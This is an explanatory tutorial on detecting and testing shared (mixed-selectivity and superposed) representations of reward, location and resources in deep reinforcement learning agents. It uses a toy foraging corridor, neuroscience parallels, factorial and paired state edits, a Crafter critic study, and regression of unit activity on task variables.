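# How to find and test shared representations of task variables in deep reinforcement learning agents

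## What it means for an agent's units to carry several variables

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, called an agent, to act by trial and error. The agent receives observations from an environment and chooses actions, some of which bring reward, and training adjusts the network's connections so that the agent collects more reward over time. The designer picks the task, the reward and the shape of the network, but training determines how the network keeps track of what matters for the task. In many trained networks, a single internal number rises and falls with several quantities at once. Anyone who wants to interpret such a network, or to change one thing about its behaviour, has to find out which quantities affect the same number.

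In a simple task, a forager moves along a corridor of six squares, numbered 0 to 5, with a spring on square 0 and food on square 5. Each step uses one unit of water from a tank that holds five, and the spring refills the tank. Eating the food gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the forager has to step with an empty tank, the episode ends with no reward. To do well, the forager must reach the food, keep track of its own location and maintain its water supply. Reward, location and water are its task variables, the quantities that matter to the task and that an experimenter can record at every step.

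### The parts of the agent

What separates this kind of learning from the training of an image classifier, as Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, explain, is that nobody gives the agent the right answer. It gets a reward or no reward after each action, so it has to explore. Most agents learn a policy, which gives the probability of each action in the current state: 0.9 for a step right, say, and 0.1 for a step left. Many also learn a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come if the agent goes on following its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

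V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here s is the current state, R₁ is the reward on the next step, R₂ is the reward on the step after that, and E is the average over possible futures. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, food one step away is worth 1 to a forager that walks straight to it, and food three steps away is worth 0.9², or 0.81.

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, used only a value function, which estimated how likely it was to win from each board position. As Botvinick and colleagues describe, it chose moves that led to positions with high estimates. An actor-critic agent has both an actor, which computes the policy, and a critic, which computes the value. *Understanding RL Vision* describes an actor-critic agent trained for around two billion timesteps on the platform game CoinRun. It had nine actions to choose from, three of which did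 nothing.

The network is a stack of layers made up of units, each of which outputs one number. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, very often the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, the units form maps called channels. All the units in a channel apply the same filter, each at a different place in the image, so a layer of 32 channels with 8 by 8 places has 2,048 units. A recurrent network also feeds part of its activity at one moment back in at the next, and this recurrent state preserves information about the past. A forager that could see only bare floor would need this state to count its steps.

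The actor and critic often take their input from the same late layer. When they do, that layer's units must carry any information about food, location and water that either one uses, but each variable need not have its own unit.

### Pure and mixed selectivity

A unit has pure selectivity if its activity u depends on only one task variable, as in u = 2w, where w is the water level. If its activity depends on two or more, it is a shared unit, which neuroscientists call a unit with mixed selectivity. The mixing is linear when the effects of the variables add up, as in u = ar + bx + c, where r and x are task variables and a, b and c are constants. It is nonlinear when the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. For instance, if u = rx, changing r has no effect while x is 0.

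Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, add to the definition the condition that the variables must be statistically independent. Location and reward are not independent for the forager, because its food is always on square 5. A unit that tracks only location will therefore become more active as the forager nears its reward, and will look shared when it is not.

*New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term "mixed selectivity" to Rigotti and colleagues, who in 2013 applied it to neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, during a complex cognitive task. The phenomenon itself is older. Tye and colleagues point out that artificial units have always summed several signals and passed the sum through a nonlinear function, which makes mixing almost unavoidable when the inputs carry different information.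 Rosenblatt's original perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks, already had a middle layer with random connections to its inputs.

Papers differ in how they use the term "mixed selectivity". *New insights on single-neuron selectivity* reserves it for nonlinear mixing and describes linear mixing as marginal in brain recordings. However, in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) cite several brain areas where researchers have observed linear mixing.

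Whether a unit counts as mixed also depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. A neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise can be described as mixing two variables or as pure for praise in general, and Tye and colleagues accept both descriptions. The same is true of units in artificial networks. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* sorted the units of a trained recurrent network by what they responded to. About 21.6% responded to both the task rule and sensory stimuli, and almost anyone would call these mixed. The paper counted another 21.8% or so as mixed because they responded to both directions of motion, but a reader who treats direction as one variable would not.

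### Two variables in two units

Let r be the reward on offer and x the forager's location, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has two units (and no ReLU, so that they can go negative):

u₁ = 0.8r + 0.6x
u₂ = −0.6r + 0.8x

Both units carry reward (r) and location (x), but weighted sums of the units recover each variable exactly. The sum 0.8u₁ − 0.6u₂ equals 0.64r + 0.48x + 0.36r − 0.48x, which is r, and 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂ equals x. With r = 1 and x = 0.5, the units' values are 1.1 and −0.2, and the two sums return 1 and 0.5. If we plot the layer's activity as a point on a plane with one axis for each unit, reward has the direction (0.8, −0.6) and location has the direction (0.6, 0.8). These directions are at right angles to each other but do not run along the axes.

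Treating a unit as if it encoded only one variable can confound an experiment. An experimenter who sees u₁ rise with reward might label it the reward unit and set it to zero to make the forager indifferent to food. The reward readout is then 0.12, roughly as intended, but the location readout changes from 0.5 to −0.16. If the forager now wanders off, the experimenter can't tell whether it has lost interest in food or lost track of its location. To raise r by 0.5 without changing x, the experimenter has to increase u₁ by 0.4 and decrease u₂ by 0.3. Adding 0.5 to u₁ alone raises r by 0.4 and x by 0.3.

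### Three features in two units

Now let the two units carry three things: food in sight, spring in sight, and tank nearly empty. Each is a feature, meaning a pattern of activity across units, usually a direction, that stands for one thing. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so the best even spacing for three is 120 degrees:

food (1, 0), spring (−0.5, 0.87), empty tank (−0.5, −0.87)

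The layer's activity is the sum of the active features' directions. Multiplying this activity by one feature's direction, unit by unit, and adding the products gives a reading of that feature. For food, the reading is the true value of food minus half the value of each other feature.

| Active features | Food reading | Spring reading | Empty-tank reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
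| Food and spring | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only food is active, applying a ReLU to the readings sets the two negative values to zero, and the output is exactly correct. When two features are active, each comes out at half strength. When all three are active, their activity cancels, leaving the layer in the same state as when no features are active.

This is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines as the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. The unwanted −0.5 is interference. It does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that they are seldom active together, and the small networks in the paper's experiments adopted arrangements of this sort when features were sparse. With the reward-and-location pair, rotating the axes recovered both variables because there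 were two numbers for two unknowns. Here there are three unknowns, and no rotation or other linear readout can recover all three from two numbers. Interference also affects edits, since pushing the activity by one unit along the food direction lowers the readings for the spring and the empty tank by 0.5 each.

People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity, a term from research on artificial networks. A polysemantic unit responds to several things that seem unrelated to people. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example, a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked that the unit was not responding to some subtle property common to cats and cars. Units like this make a network hard to follow from layer to layer, because a connection between two units with five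 meanings each amounts to 25 connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

Superposition would explain such units, since a network with more features than units must have some units that represent more than one feature. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other explanations. The simplest is that the features are at right angles to each other but happen not to line up with the units, as in the reward-and-location pair. Another is that the network is multiplying two numbers, x and y, which it can do by computing (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. For a meal of size 3 that is there half the time, this gives 12.25/4 − 6.25/4 = 1.5, the expected meal. The units that approximate (x + y)² become more active when either number is large, so they look polysemantic to someone who varies one input at a time, even though the layer holds only two quantities.

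A direction can also seem polysemantic because the researcher doesn't recognize the one variable it tracks. In a comment under the same post, a reader imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's value rises with temperature and also when two gases mix, so the researcher labels it polysemantic. This risk is smaller for a foraging agent, because the experimenter knows the rules of the corridor, but the network may still rely on quantities that nobody thought to list.

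### A unit that fires only for a conjunction

Change the task a little. The corridor now has two food patches, one west and one east, and a patch that paid on the last visit will pay again, while a patch that did not pay means that the food is in the other one. Let r be 1 if the last visit paid and x be 1 if that visit was to the east; otherwise each is 0. Consider the unit

u = max(0, r + x − 1)

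The unit is 1 when the forager has just eaten in the east and 0 in the other three situations. This is nonlinear mixing, because the unit equals r when x = 1 and carries no information about r when x = 0.

Such a unit lets the next layer make decisions that no weighted sum of r and x can make. For example, the forager should go east if it was fed in the east or went hungry in the west, which is when r and x are equal. Suppose the next layer compares ar + bx + c with a threshold. The totals are c and a + b + c in the two "east" situations, and a + c and b + c in the two "west" situations. Both pairs add up to a + b + 2c, so no threshold can have both east totals on one side and both west totals on the other. With the conjunction unit u included, the weighted sum 1 − r − x + 2u is 1 in both east situations and 0 in both west ones.

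Tye and colleagues explain this geometrically. If a layer holds r and x only in pure or linearly mixed units, however many, the four situations lie at the corners of a flat figure, and a simple readout can separate them only with a straight line. A nonlinear unit lifts one corner off the plane. The figure becomes a tetrahedron, and a flat cut can separate its corners into any two groups. As the number of situations grows, the groupings that need the extra dimensions become the large majority. They also caution that a network that learns a single task by backpropagation, with detailed error signals for every unit, may need only the few mixtures that the task requires. This caution is especially relevant to agents, whose layers can be full of shared units and still have few dimensions.

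According to Kaufman and colleagues, nonlinear mixing worsens generalisation and often increases sensitivity to noise. For example, a readout that learned to get r from u on visits to the east patch would indicate no reward on every visit to the west. The two-unit code u₁, u₂ avoids this error because the direction for reward stays the same wherever the forager is. However, *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes make a representation more reliable under noise, and its argument does not assume a linear readout.

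You would not predict from the conjunction unit's average response what happens when it is removed. Averaged over location, u is 0.5 after a reward and 0 otherwise, so it looks like a reward unit. Averaged over reward, it likewise looks like a location unit. With u set to zero, the forager walks away from the food after a meal in the east but still behaves correctly in the other three situations.

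### What "multiplexed" means

Papers use the term "multiplexing" in different ways. *Time Is of the Essence* uses the engineering definition, in which one transmission line carries several independent signals, and the line can be a single neuron or a population. *Out of the single‐neuron straitjacket* applies the word to simultaneous encoding in general and also to special forms, such as a code in which unsynchronised spikes carry the intensity of a stimulus and synchronised spikes carry its high-contrast features. In *Functional architecture of executive control and associated event-related potentials in macaques*, the multiplexing neurons give one signal around a successful stop and another when reinforcement arrives. *Neural population activity for memory* describes multiplexing across time points and classifies simultaneous activity along orthogonal directions as parallel processing,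 so u₁ and u₂ would not be a multiplexed code under its usage.

The broad sense of multiplexing is more useful for agents. In this sense, a code is multiplexed if the same units carry several variables in a form that a readout can separate. The variables can be separated by direction, as with u₁ and u₂, or by the size of an activation. For example, if a unit's activation is ten times the number of the current target plus the water level, a value of 23 means target 2 and water level 3, though separating the digits takes a nonlinear readout. In a convolutional layer, the position of a peak within a channel can encode a location while its height encodes something else. This could plausibly happen in the agent in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which plays Procgen Heist, a maze game with up to three keys to collect before a gem. A recurrent unit might also carry different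 variables at different times, such as reward just after a meal and water the rest of the time.

### Why value is a special variable

Value differs from the other variables on the list, such as location and water, because it is defined as a function of them. We return to the corridor with the spring on square 0 and the food on square 5, set γ to 0.9, and assume that the forager takes the shortest route it can survive.

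| Location | Water 5 | Water 2 | Water 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 2 (three steps from food) | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Square 4 (one step from food) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On square 2 with two units of water, the forager cannot reach the food directly. It has to go back two squares to drink and then walk five to the food, and a reward on the seventh step is worth 0.9⁶, or 0.53. With one unit of water, it can reach neither the spring nor the food. On square 4, the food is one step away, so the forager can reach it with either amount of water.

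A unit whose activity equals value would vary with both location and water. The effect of water would also depend on location, with a drop of 0.81 on one square and no change on the other, so the unit would meet the definition of nonlinear mixed selectivity for location and water. Yet it would carry only a single number, and nobody could recover the forager's position from it, because a reading of 0 fits squares 2 and 3 equally well when the forager has one unit of water. Kaufman and colleagues similarly warn that a neuron that seems to mix the size of a reward with its probability might be unmixed with respect to the value of the action.

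Finding value in an actor-critic agent is also unsurprising. The critic's output is usually a weighted sum of the units in the last layer it reads, so some direction in that layer gives the critic's estimate exactly. It is less clear whether individual units follow value or the variables that value depends on. Song and colleagues trained a recurrent agent to choose between juices, in a task that other researchers had used with monkeys. According to Botvinick and colleagues, they found units that resembled neurons tracking the value of the preferred choice, the value of one particular juice, or the identity of the juice chosen. These quantities often vary together, so telling them apart requires choice sets in which they diverge.

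The corridor needs the same treatment, because value and location are almost impossible to tell apart there when the forager has plenty of water. Varying the meal's worth can separate them. If the forager has plenty of water and is on square 4, with a meal worth 0.81 on square 5, the value is 0.81. The value is the same if the forager is on square 2 with as much water and the meal on square 5 is worth 1. A unit that follows only value will have the same activity in both states, but a unit that follows location will not.

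## Setting up states in which reward, location and resources vary separately

An agent's own behaviour is the first source of false findings about its units, because it can make task variables change together. Suppose the forager leaves the spring with a full tank and walks straight to the food. At square n, it has taken n steps and its water level is 5 − n. In recordings of this walk, a unit that tracks water looks just like one that tracks location or counts steps.

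### A water unit that looks like a location unit

The problem remains when behaviour ties the variables together only loosely. Suppose that most episodes start at the spring with a full tank, but a few start on another square with an arbitrary supply of water. We take 100 recorded states in which the forager is on square 1 or square 4 and has one or four units of water:

| | Water 4 | Water 1 |
|---|---|---|
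| Square 1 | 45 states | 5 states |
| Square 4 | 5 states | 45 states |

The correlation between water and location is −0.8. Suppose a unit codes water alone, u = w. Its average activity is 3.7 on square 1 and 1.3 on square 4, with an overall mean of 2.5 and a variance of 2.25. Each square's average lies 1.2 from the overall mean, so location accounts for 1.2² = 1.44 of the variance, or 64%, which is the square of the correlation. If we keep only the 50 states with four units of water, the unit's activity is 4 on both squares and does not vary with location.

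Recording more episodes would not help, because the forager would keep behaving the same way and the false relationship would only look more certain.

Neuroscientists have the same trouble with animals that steer themselves. Krumin, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Decision and navigation in mouse parietal cortex*, recorded from mice that walked down a virtual corridor and turned left or right at the end. A neuron's activity followed the mouse's position and heading, whichever way it finally went. The neurons seemed to fall into two groups, one for each choice, because the mice began to turn towards their chosen side well before the end. Adding heading to a model with position and choice improved its correlation with the recordings by 6.1%, while adding choice to a model with position and heading improved it by 0.4%. Krumin and colleagues had to leave out the stretches of corridor where heading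 and choice were too closely correlated to tell apart, which always included the end.

### Building the states

The experimenter first lists the task variables and everything else that might vary with them. For an agent, the usual confounds are the time since the episode began, the last action and the objects in view. The experimenter then computes the correlation between every pair. *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* computed these correlations for seven variables and used them as a baseline for judging the correlations it found in neurons' responses.

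The list of possible confounds should include things that have no role in the game's rules. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) changed the score displayed on the screen in the Atari game Amidar. Their agent collected less reward, typically because it died earlier. Making the list takes almost no effort, but it covers only the confounds that somebody thought of.

A statistical correction is the next easiest option. *Amplitude modulations of cortical sensory responses in pulsatile evidence accumulation* replaced six correlated variables with six uncorrelated combinations, each as close as possible to one of the originals, and repeated the analysis. This needs no new recordings, and it worked well in that study because the correlations were low. It can't provide data on combinations that never occurred, such as a forager near the food with a full tank.

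The experimenter can get some of those combinations by making the agent's play less regular. *Explore-Go* (2024) points out that states along an agent's best routes contain correlations that disappear over the wider set of states it could reach. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reached such states by forcing 10 or 20 random actions, or by letting the agent take over partway through a game that a person or another agent had started. These methods are easy to apply, but they usually change several variables at once, so they reduce confounding without removing it.

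A factorial set removes it by giving every combination of the chosen values equal weight. With 25 states in each cell of the table above, the water unit averages 2.5 on both squares, so location explains none of the unit's variance. A factorial set also makes it possible to measure nonlinear mixing by computing the interaction, the difference between a variable's effects in two settings. For the forager's value function, the interaction is 0.81, because losing four units of water lowers the value by 0.81 on square 2 and does not change it on square 4.

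The main drawback of a factorial set is its size. Four squares, five water levels and three meal sizes make 60 states, and crossing these with two possible last actions and three times in the episode makes 360. The experimenter also needs a version of the game whose state can be set directly, and some combinations may be impossible in play.

Comparing pairs of states takes less work. The experimenter copies a recorded state, changes one variable and runs the network on both versions. Everything else stays the same, including confounds the experimenter hasn't identified. But each pair only shows the effect of one change in one setting, so the experimenter needs to test pairs from a representative sample of settings.

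Changing only one thing can also be hard. Moving the forager from square 2 to square 4 brings it nearer to the food and takes it further from the spring. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters other relevant aspects of the situation, and they give the example of teleporting the agent to a new position. To change location while keeping the distance to the food constant, the experimenter has to move the food as well.

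Atrey and colleagues also recommend editing the game's state and letting the game redraw the screen, because edits to pixels can produce images that the game would never draw. They used this method to test heat maps of the pixels that affect a trained network's output in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the strong response at a tunnel through the bricks did not reliably follow the tunnel and depended heavily on where the tunnel was. Such heat maps had seemed to support the common belief that trained agents aim the ball at tunnels.

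Editing one frame is not enough for a recurrent agent, because its recurrent state still reflects the unedited past. Instead, an object can be swapped or moved from the start and the whole trajectory replayed with the same actions. The study of the Heist agent used parallel rollouts of this kind. Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, similarly moved a hidden reward along an otherwise unchanged virtual track while recording place cells, neurons that fire at particular locations, in living animals. Moving the reward revealed two groups of cells that would have been indistinguishable had it stayed in one place. About 21% of the place cells still fired at the same point on the track, while about 16% shifted to the same position relative to the new reward.

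Replay requires a complete run for every swap. It can also force the agent to take actions that no longer make sense, such as walking past food that is now in front of it.

Finally, the experimenter should check whether the edited states could occur in play. Witty and colleagues sort states into those the agent meets under its own policy, those it could reach by acting differently, and those it cannot reach by any sequence of actions. If every episode starts at the spring, the agent cannot reach square 4 with four units of water, because walking there uses four of its five units.

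A network can perform badly in states that normal play can't reach. In Amidar, the player earns reward by covering line segments on a board. Witty and colleagues filled in one segment before the game began, which put the agent slightly closer to finishing, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. Across their edited states, the agent consistently predicted more reward than it collected. They also compared the last layer's activations with those from training, and the distances were greatest for the edits that harmed play most. The same distance can be used to flag edited states that the network may handle badly. Removing flagged states leaves gaps in the factorial set, so the variables may become correlated again in the states that remain.

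### Choosing the layer and the network

The experimenter also has to choose where to record, and the agent's design affects what they find there. If the actor and critic are output networks (heads) on a shared stack of layers (the trunk), both read from the trunk's last layer, so finding reward, location and water represented together there is partly a result of the design. If the actor and critic are separate networks, the information each needs doesn't have to pass through the same units, though each network may still mix variables to compute its own output.

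*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the actor and critic heads interfere with each other in a shared trunk, because choosing actions and predicting returns can require different features. With a full tank, the forager should step right on both square 2 and square 4, so the actor can treat the two squares alike. The critic must produce different outputs for them because their values are 0.81 and 1.

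*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared separate networks with a shared trunk with two heads in Go on a 9 by 9 board. After 200 million evaluations, the separate networks had a win rate of 61% and the shared trunk had 53%. By 800 million, both were at 89%. The separate networks took twice as much computation, so the shared trunk did better when both used the same amount.

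Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, examined what each network represents once they are separate. They trained agents with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used actor-critic algorithm) and two related algorithms. The main tests used Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. After training, they measured the mutual information between a layer's output and several other quantities:

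I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an agent steps left and right equally often and the layer's output always reveals which, the mutual information between output and action is 1 bit. If the output reveals nothing about the action, it is 0. Garcin and colleagues estimated these quantities from 4,096 timesteps, using the distances between neighbouring data points. For PPO, the separate networks differed from a shared trunk as follows:

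| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the pattern with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only has to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject, while the critic has to estimate how much reward is still available, which depends on the number of parts left and therefore on the level. A representation that held only the value would not let the agent act well, because it would not show whether the current part is defective. In their scaling test on PPO, separate networks outperformed a shared model with four times as many parameters.

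The 37% rise in value information in the actor is surprising because nothing trains a separate actor to predict value. Garcin and colleagues traced it to the states that the agents visited. The critic's estimates still guide the actor's training, and the agents with separate networks collected observations that contained more information about value. The share of this information that the actor's layer extracted barely changed, from 89.3% with a shared trunk to 90.1% with separate networks. Running both agents on the same states would remove this confound. Differences in the visited states explain less of the fall in information about the level, because the share extracted also fell, from 65.2% to 52.3%.

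These measures describe whole layers, so they do not show whether individual units specialise. Someone looking for shared units could start with the last layer of a shared trunk and train a second agent with separate actor and critic networks as a control. If units that mix value with location are common in the trunk but rare in the separate actor, the shared trunk is a likely explanation.

### What a critic responds to in Crafter

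In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) applied paired and factorial designs to the critic of a PPO agent. The agent played Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. Each of the 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond, gives a reward of 1 the first time the player completes it in an episode. Gaining a point of health gives 0.1 and losing one gives −0.1. Health has a maximum of 9 and slowly falls when food, water or energy runs out.

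Naderi and colleagues trained the agent in Craftax-Classic, which *Craftax* (2024) introduced as a much faster reimplementation of Crafter. The agent received its surroundings and inventory as symbols instead of pixels, so the experimenters could precisely edit a single square or item. It also had no memory of earlier steps, so an edited observation could not conflict with anything it remembered.

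Training ran for 100 billion steps, and the experiments used the network saved at 10 billion. With its weights frozen, the agent played 10,000 evaluation episodes, or about 9.4 million steps. It completed almost every achievement in most episodes but collected a diamond in only 35.0% of episodes. It ended 69.0% of episodes by walking into lava, which carried no penalty. A second agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, did not end episodes this way and did better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant.

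To test the critic, the experimenters make several edited versions of each selected state and use the rules of the game to decide how their values should be ordered, including which should be highest. They then run the critic on every version and count the state as a success only if the predictions satisfy the whole ordering. The success rate is the fraction of states that are successes. The last column below gives the expected rate for a critic that assigns values at random.

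| Test | Expected ordering | States | Success rate | Random critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory swap | A late inventory lowers value in both early and late surroundings | 10,000 pairs | 89.1% | 25% |
| Diamond | Diamond with iron pickaxe has the highest value of four combinations | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron | Iron with stone pickaxe has the highest value of four combinations | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
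| Plant | A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Water | Visible water adds most value when health and water level are both low | 9,473 | 82.25% | 23% |
| Food | A visible cow adds most value when health and food level are both low | 9,692 | 83.24% | 23% |

For the inventory swap, Naderi and colleagues exchanged only the 12 inventory entries between two states from each episode, one a fifth of the way through and the other four fifths of the way through. The late inventory usually lowered the predicted value, although it contained better tools. Each achievement is rewarded only once and the agent has no memory, so the critic appears to use the inventory as a record of rewards already collected. The network has learned this confound because inventory items correlate with past achievements during normal play.

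The diamond states came from the moment before the agent first mined a diamond in an episode. The experimenters kept or removed the iron pickaxe, and kept the visible diamonds or replaced them with stone. They left out states in which the agent had the materials to make a new pickaxe immediately. The iron test used the same design with a stone pickaxe. Stone was not quite a neutral replacement in either test, because the agent can also mine it.

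The diamond ordering does not prove an interaction by itself. A critic could start at 0.2, add 0.5 for a diamond and add 0.3 for a pickaxe. It would predict 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with only the pickaxe, 0.7 with only the diamond and 1.0 with both. This critic would always pass the ordering test, even though it values the pickaxe the same with or without a diamond to mine. The inventory swap makes this explanation less likely, since extra items generally lower the actual critic's predictions, but the swap changed whole inventories rather than the pickaxe alone.

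The water and food tests measure the interaction. Let Δ(h, r) be the value that the critic adds for visible water when health is h and the agent's water level is r. The critic passes only if Δ(2, 0) is positive and larger than Δ(2, 9), Δ(9, 0) and Δ(9, 9). A critic that only added up separate effects would have the same Δ in all four conditions and fail. At low health, the critic added more value for visible water when the agent was thirsty than when it was well-watered in 98.47% of states. When the agent was thirsty, the critic added more value at low health than at full health in 85.63% of states. The critic's predictions therefore depend jointly on the surroundings, the agent's supplies and its health, though the effect of health is less consistent.

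### Whether the swapped states are natural

Some edited states clearly resemble normal play. The agent often sees unripe plants, and it may find a diamond before it has an iron pickaxe. It can also have full health when its food, water or energy is almost empty. Just before the agent entered lava, 57.2% of states had full health and 99.2% had at least one of these supplies at two or below. Other combinations are more doubtful. For example, the agent may be unable to get deep into a cave with an early inventory, because it needs tools to dig its way there.

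Unfamiliar inputs are a bigger problem for the diamond and iron tests than for the inventory swap. In the diamond and iron tests, the unedited state should always have the highest value, so a critic that predicted lower values for anything unusual would pass. In the inventory swap, the edited state should have the higher value in one comparison and the lower value in the other, so a critic that raised or lowered its predictions for all edited states would fail one of them. A useful control for the diamond test would be to change an equally large but irrelevant part of the scene and see whether the prediction also falls. The last-layer distances that Witty and colleagues used would also help here.

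The diamond, iron and plant states all come from just before the agent succeeded, so they show how the critic values something within the agent's immediate reach, not something the agent would have to travel to. The confidence intervals for the success rates are within about one percentage point, but they reflect only variation between episodes. All of the results in the table come from one trained agent, and another training run might produce a different critic.

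The experiments measure only the critic's output, so they cannot show which units encode inventory, surroundings or health. However, the output is usually a weighted sum of the units in the last layer. If every unit in that layer simply added the effects of health, water level and visible water, the output would add them too, and Δ would be the same in all four conditions. Because Δ differs, at least one unit in such a layer must combine some of these variables nonlinearly, but the same result could come from a single unit or from most of the layer.

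## Measuring what each unit responds to

To find out which variables a unit combines, the experimenter records its activity in states where those variables vary separately, then fits a model that predicts the activity from their values.

Suppose the corridor now has food at one end or the other, so being near food no longer means being on the right. R is 1 if food is near, S is 1 if the water tank is at least half full, and L is 1 if the forager is in the right half of the corridor. Otherwise, each is 0. The experimenter records the same number of states for each of the eight combinations, and one unit has these mean activities:

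| | R = 0, S = 0 | R = 1, S = 0 | R = 0, S = 1 | R = 1, S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| L = 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

### Plotting and fitting one unit

The experimenter starts by plotting the unit's mean activity against each variable, with a separate line for each combination of the other two. All four lines for location rise by 0.4. The lines for reward rise by 0.6 when the tank is low and by 1.1 when it is high. Averaging over tank levels would give a rise of 0.85, which does not occur at either level.

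Averaging can also create a false effect. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in a brain area just above the eyes while two monkeys decided whether to hold their gaze still for several seconds in return for up to eight drops of juice. Averaged over accepted and rejected offers, one neuron's response to offer size seemed to reverse partway through the trial. This happened because, late in the trial, the neuron fired more when the monkey rejected an offer, and the monkeys rejected small offers more often. Plotting accepted and rejected offers separately exposes this kind of mistake.

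For a variable with many values, such as position in a maze, a heat map of the unit's mean activity at each place shows what the unit responds to. A layer can produce hundreds of these maps. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first clustered the maps from its navigation agents, and the clusters suggested which features to test.

The experimenter should also check that the unit varies at all. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022) ranked units by how much they helped predict an agent's position relative to its starting point. The top-ranked unit was almost constant, with a variance of 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ across the validation episodes. It may have carried the information only in combination with other units, which the method could not show.

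The next step is a regression. With two values per variable, the full model has three main effects, three interactions between pairs and one interaction between all three variables:

u = b₀ + b₁R + b₂S + b₃L + b₄RS + b₅RL + b₆SL + b₇RSL

The R by S interaction is the effect of reward with a high tank minus its effect with a low tank, (2.3 − 1.2) − (1.6 − 1.0) = 0.5. It is 0.5 on the right side of the corridor too, so b₇ is 0. Location adds 0.4 whatever the other two variables are, so b₅ and b₆ are also 0. The fitted equation is

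u = 1.0 + 0.6R + 0.2S + 0.4L + 0.5RS

The unit therefore mixes reward and resource nonlinearly, and mixes location with both of them linearly.

The coefficient of 0.6 is the effect of reward only when the tank is low, because the RS term is then 0. Coding each variable as −0.5 and 0.5 instead gives a coefficient of 0.85, the average effect. Both are correct, but coefficients from two studies are comparable only if the studies coded their variables in the same way.

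Some studies fit a separate regression for each condition instead of including an interaction. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) regressed the activity of convolutional units on the coherence of a moving stimulus, separately for leftward and rightward motion, in ten trained agents. This shows whether a unit's activity varies with coherence in each direction, but it doesn't test whether the two slopes differ. Suppose a unit has a slope of 0.30 for leftward motion and 0.15 for rightward, each with a standard error of 0.12. The unit looks selective for leftward motion because only that slope is significant, but the difference between the slopes, 0.15 with a standard error of 0.17, could easily be chance.

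The experimenter also has to decide whether to record a unit before or after its nonlinear function. The conjunction unit max(0, r + x − 1) adds reward and location before the ReLU, so the two variables interact only after it. Both measurements are valid, but the next layer receives the value after the ReLU.

### Testing the model on held-out episodes

Extra terms always improve a model's fit to the data used to fit it, so the experimenter should fit the model on some episodes and test it on others. The comparison uses nested models, each containing all the terms of the one before. Suppose that the unit's activity in individual states varies around the means above with a standard deviation of 0.5. Given a very large sample, the models explain these shares of the variance in held-out states:

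| Terms in the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| R | 33.6% |
| R, S | 43.1% |
| R, S, L | 50.5% |
| R, S, L, RS | 53.4% |
| All seven terms | 53.4% |

Adding the interaction raises explained variance by only 2.9 percentage points, even though a high tank nearly doubles the effect of reward. A large interaction can therefore explain little additional variance, so the experimenter should report both the size of the interaction and the variance it adds.

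The last model gains nothing from its three extra terms, and in a small sample it would predict slightly less accurately because it would fit them to noise. On average, estimating one extra term adds about 0.25/n to the squared error on held-out states, where 0.25 is the variance of the noise and n is the number of independent states. Including the real interaction lowers the squared error by about 0.016, so it improves predictions once n exceeds about 16.

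When variables are correlated, how much each one seems to contribute depends on the order in which they are added to the model. In that case, it is better to start with the full model and remove one variable at a time, along with its interactions. A variable that improves the fit only when another is left out may have no effect of its own.

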